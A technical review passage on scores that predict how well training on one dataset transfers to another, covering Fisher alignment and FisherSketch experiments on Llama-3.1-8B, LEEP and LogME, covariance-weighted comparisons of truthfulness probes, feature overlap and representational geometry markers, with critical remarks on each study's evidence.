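Sweeney proves that no measure based only on activations can always detect this. Suppose a network has four outputs: cat, dog, ship and lorry. One task uses only the first two labels and another only the last two, and each gives the other's labels a probability of 0. If the network gives the correct answer "cat" a probability of 0.7, the error is (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0). In the other task, an error might be (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4). Then

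g·g′ = (a·a′)(e·e′) = 0

whatever the activations are, so the updates are orthogonal. If both tasks have the same activations on a shared set of images, the measure must give them the same score as it gives a task compared with itself.

The theorem proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show how common they are. The example gets an exact zero by assigning zero probability to the other task's labels. Sweeney also tested less extreme cases with artificial labels, keeping the activations fixed so that CKA stayed at 1. The alignment of the updates was 0.79 when the tasks shared all their labels, 0.35 when they shared half and 0.06 when they shared none.

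This alignment is the cosine between two datasets' Fisher matrices, where F is the average of ggᵀ over a dataset. For independent examples from datasets A and B,

⟨F_A, F_B⟩ = E [(a·a′)² (e·e′)²]

The expression inside the brackets is a kernel for pairs of activations and errors, so Fisher alignment is the cosine between two kernel mean embeddings. Sweeney splits it into three factors:

Fisher alignment = activation alignment × error alignment × ρ

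Activation alignment is the second-moment alignment defined earlier, and error alignment is the same cosine computed from error vectors. The coupling ratio ρ is defined as the value that makes the equation true, so the split is exact. The ratio equals 1 if errors are independent of activations within each dataset.

Coupling can matter even when the activations and errors are each perfectly aligned. Suppose photographs produce the activations (1,0) and drawings produce (0,1), and each dataset has equally many of both. In one dataset, the model confuses cats with dogs in photographs and ships with lorries in drawings. In the other, it confuses ships with lorries in photographs and cats with dogs in drawings, with errors of the same size. The activation and error alignments are both 1, but the two datasets produce orthogonal updates, so ρ = 0.

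Sweeney compared the product of the first two factors, ignoring ρ, with the exact Fisher alignment between image networks trained on the same dataset. The correlation was 0.98 for 75 pairs of convolutional networks but −0.34 for 40 pairs of vision transformers. CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the exact Fisher alignment on the vision transformers.

Fisher alignment cannot detect reversed labels, however, because squaring removes the sign of each inner product. If the output layer starts by giving both answers a probability of 0.5, the two datasets with activations X and opposite labels have opposite errors for each input, (−0.5, 0.5) in one and (0.5, −0.5) in the other. Their Fisher matrices are identical, so the alignment is 1, even though their average updates point in opposite directions.

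### FisherSketch on 100 text domains

Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the second-moment matrix of its errors would take up about 61 GiB per dataset. FisherSketch, Sweeney's method for estimating Fisher alignment, avoids storing it. It draws random vectors r, r′, s and s′ whose entries are all 1 or −1, and computes

ψ(a, e) = (r·a)(s·e)(r′·a)(s′·e)

The average of (r·a)(r·a′) over the random signs is a·a′, so the product of ψ for two examples averages (a·a′)²(e·e′)². FisherSketch calculates 4,096 values of ψ for each example and averages each one over the dataset. The resulting summary takes up 16 KB, and the cosine between two such summaries estimates the alignment. The method needs a correct answer for every example, which in ordinary text is the next token.

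Sweeney tested it on 100 text domains. For each target domain, the scores ranked 24 randomly chosen source domains. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the sources with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was the share of the possible improvement in loss that a source achieved:

transfer = (loss before training − loss after training on the source) / (loss before training − loss after training on the target)

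The table gives averages over three random seeds. Regret is in the same units as transfer.

| Score | Best source ranked first | Best source in top three | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| FisherSketch | 45.7% | 87.3% | 0.119 |
| Activation alignment alone | 46.3% | 85.0% | 0.114 |
| Error alignment alone | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.210 |
| Similar loss before training | 28% | not reported | not reported |
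| Random choice | 4.2% | 12.5% | not reported |

Activation alignment did as well as FisherSketch, since their 0.6-point difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that activations can be enough to predict transfer when the candidates are ordinary texts of different kinds.

But the test may have been easier than it looks. The 100 domains are slices of only eight datasets, including Wikipedia articles, film reviews and news stories, with 12 or 13 slices from each. Suppose the best source is always another slice of the target's own dataset, and a score shows only which slices come from that dataset. Choosing at random among those slices would then find the best source about 43% of the time, and put it in the top three about 87% of the time. The results for the first three scores in the table are all close to these values. The experiment therefore gives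 little evidence that any of them can be used to choose between sources from different datasets.

A smaller experiment used nine groups of molecules written as strings of characters. Sweeney put 20 example molecules from one group in the prompt and measured how much they improved the model's predictions of molecules from another. FisherSketch had a correlation of 0.53 with this improvement, error alignment 0.52 and activation alignment 0.37. The first two correlations were statistically significant and the third was not, but with only nine groups, the difference between 0.53 and 0.37 is weak evidence that errors add information.

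### When only the answer word changes

Activation similarity fails most clearly in an experiment where the activations could not differ between conditions. Sweeney used three datasets of two-choice questions, ended every prompt with "The answer is", and varied only the answer words: Yes/No, True/False, Correct/Wrong, Right/Wrong, Positive/Negative, and a reversed version in which "No" meant true and "Yes" meant false. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt do not depend on the word that follows.

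For each pair of answer words, the task was to choose which of the other five would be the best source. Activation alignment was the same for all five, so it did no better than chance (20%). The choice was correct 66.7% of the time with FisherSketch and 72.2% with error alignment alone. With three datasets, three seeds and six targets, that is 36 and 39 correct choices out of 54, a difference too small to show that the simpler score is better.

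The successful choices may have required little more than identifying shared answer words. In the one run for which Sweeney gives all the error alignments, the alignment was 0.91 between Yes/No and its reversed version, 0.30 between Correct/Wrong and Right/Wrong, and at most 0.02 for every other pair. Counting shared answer words would have led to the same choice for four of the six targets.

Training on reversed labels reduced the loss about 70% as much as training on the correct Yes/No labels. Before training, the model gave the correct answer "Yes" a probability of only about 5%, because it spread probability over many other words. After training on reversed labels, it gave "Yes" about 30% and the wrong answer "No" about 60%. The loss fell because the model had learned to answer with one of these two words. But it had also learned the wrong rule and now preferred the wrong answer, so the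 same source could look helpful when measured by loss and harmful when measured by accuracy.

FisherSketch's theory covers only the output layer, but in this experiment LoRA changed only attention weights, not the output layer. The link between Fisher alignment and transfer here is therefore an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee. The method also requires both datasets to use the same vocabulary or set of labels.

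The activation score in these experiments was second-moment alignment rather than CKA. But because the activations were identical, CKA would also have been 1 for every pair, and the centroid distance and MMD would have been 0. A researcher could avoid this problem by recording activations after the answer word, as Hsiung and colleagues did with safety data.

Information about errors does not always predict transfer better than activations do. Sweeney compared eight vision transformers with different sets of labels. Their output layers did not match, so the scores based on updates used internal layers instead. The rank correlation with transfer after LoRA training was 0.66 for CKA, which compares activations, but at most 0.32 for the scores based on updates.

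### Scores that use target labels

LEEP and LogME are older scores that use the target's labels. LEEP takes a classifier trained on the source and records which source labels z it predicts for each target input x. From these predictions it estimates p(y|z), the probability of target label y given source label z, and then computes

LEEP = average of log Σ_z p(y|z) p(z|x)

If every prediction is certain and the target label can be determined exactly from it, LEEP is 0, its highest value. If two labels are equally common and the predictions give no information about them, LEEP is log ½, or −0.69. For the two datasets with opposite labels, LEEP is 0, because it matches "yes" in one with "no" in the other. This score is right if the team will retrain the output layer on target labels, but misleading if they will use the source classifier unchanged.

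LogME measures how well a linear model could explain the target labels from the activations, without using the source labels. It averages over many possible weights so that a model does not score well merely by fitting noise.

Both scores rank trained models, so a researcher using them to rank candidate training sets would first have to train a model on each one. FisherSketch needs only the original model. Large vocabularies are another obstacle, since the table of p(y|z) for 128,256 source tokens and as many target tokens would have about 16 billion entries.

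In a small test with five levels of label overlap, the correlation with the gain from transfer was 0.976 for LogME, 0.964 for LEEP and 0.977 for error alignment. Sweeney notes that overlap increased steadily across the test, so any score that increases with overlap would also correlate strongly with the gain. The test therefore cannot show which of the three predicts the gain best.

### Comparing the probes themselves

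A more direct way to use labels is to train a probe on each dataset and compare the probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) did this with probes trained on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish true from false or honest from dishonest text. The datasets covered five kinds of truth (such as empirical facts, logic and ethics), several tests of deception, and sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

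A linear probe has a weight vector w and gives activation vector x the score w·x. The plain cosine between two probes' weights treats all directions in activation space equally. Ying and colleagues instead weight the directions by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

covariance-weighted cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose the probes have weights (1,0) and (1,1), so their plain cosine is 0.71. If the first neuron has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is 0.995, because the second neuron barely affects either score. If the variances are swapped, the weighted cosine is 0.10.

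Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on one dataset on another and measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The weighted cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100, so most of the terms in the plain cosine came from directions that had little effect on the probes' scores.

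The formula fits closely because it is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test dataset was almost always right on that data, so another probe whose scores correlated strongly with its scores had to do well too. The result explains why probes transfer, but it doesn't save any labelling, because training a probe on the test dataset requires labels that a researcher could use to test the other probe directly.

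Unlike Fisher alignment, the weighted cosine keeps its sign, so it can detect a reversal. The prompts in one dataset told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as violating the user's expectation, which reversed the usual labels. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. If a single predictor works for both ordinary and reversed labels, the joint error is small, so the failure to transfer between datasets must come from a difference in their inputs. The instruction to be dishonest probably caused this difference by changing the activations enough for the joint probe to treat the two settings differently. Two tasks can therefore share a predictor even when transfer between them is poor.

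Further training can also change how well probes transfer. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. A similarity score computed before such training might not describe the model afterwards.

### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, gives a different explanation for why tasks at similar distances from a source can transfer differently. One factor is the feature overlap rate, the average share of a target activation vector's squared length that lies in the directions used by the source:

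feature overlap = average of ‖projection of x onto the source directions‖² / ‖x‖²

A predictor trained on the source learns nothing about directions the source never uses. X and 3X use the same two directions, so their feature overlap is 1, although their Gaussian MMD is 0.791. If a source activates only the first neuron and a target activates only the second, their overlap is 0, even if their centroids coincide.

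The other factor is task complexity, which Gao defines as the entropy of the target's subtasks. If subtask i makes up a share πᵢ of the target, the complexity is −Σπᵢ log πᵢ, so a target with many equally common subtasks has high complexity. In the experiment, these shares are estimated by clustering the target activations.

For six pairs of language tasks, Gao fine-tuned BERT on one task and tested it on the other without further training. Gao reports that overlap and complexity together explained 83% of the variance in error, while MMD explained 7% and the Wasserstein distance 9%. The published values for the six pairs do not support this contrast. Straight-line fits give an R² of 0.92 for the Wasserstein distance, about the same as for overlap (0.94) and complexity (0.96), and 0.35 for MMD.

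Two other details are doubtful. Four of the six pairs had targets with two labels and therefore two clusters, so their entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The reported values for these four pairs ranged from 0.89 to 1.18. The proof of the accompanying error bound assumes that √(1 − overlap) is at most 1 − overlap, which is false for any overlap between 0 and 1. For example, when the overlap is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and 1 − overlap is 0.25.

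Feature overlap remains a plausible reason for poor transfer, but this experiment is weak evidence that it predicts transfer better than a distance between distributions does. Neither feature overlap nor the distance uses the target's labels, so reversing those labels would leave both unchanged.

### Predicting transfer without target data

Some models may transfer poorly to almost any new task because their activations have become too specialised. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in image networks, using only data from the original task. They examined the cloud of activation vectors that each class of images produces in the last layer before the output.

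They built on a theory of how many neurons are needed to separate such clouds. After projecting the activations onto a random subspace, one can check whether a linear classifier still separates the classes. The critical number of neurons is the smallest number of dimensions at which it does so at least half of the time, and the theory gives

critical number = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds and R their effective radius. Ψ is their utility, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when clouds of a given dimension and radius are easier to separate. These quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for classification. For two classes with D = 20, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.8, the critical number is 25. Halving D to 10 reduces it to 12.5, so lower-dimensional clouds make the original classes easier to separate.

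Chou and colleagues trained networks with five architectures and many training settings on one set of classes, such as CIFAR-10, and tested them on classes they had never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly equal accuracy on the original classes could perform very differently on the new ones. Effective dimension and utility predicted performance on the new classes much better than accuracy on the original classes did, and lower values of both were associated with worse transfer.

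The researchers then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 architectures trained on ImageNet. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights transferred better for architectures where they had higher effective dimension and utility. This is useful evidence because the two sets came from different training methods that the researchers did not control.

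These measurements help choose between trained models, but each model's values are the same for every target, so they cannot show that one model suits medical images and another suits aircraft. Like LEEP and LogME, they rank models rather than training sets.
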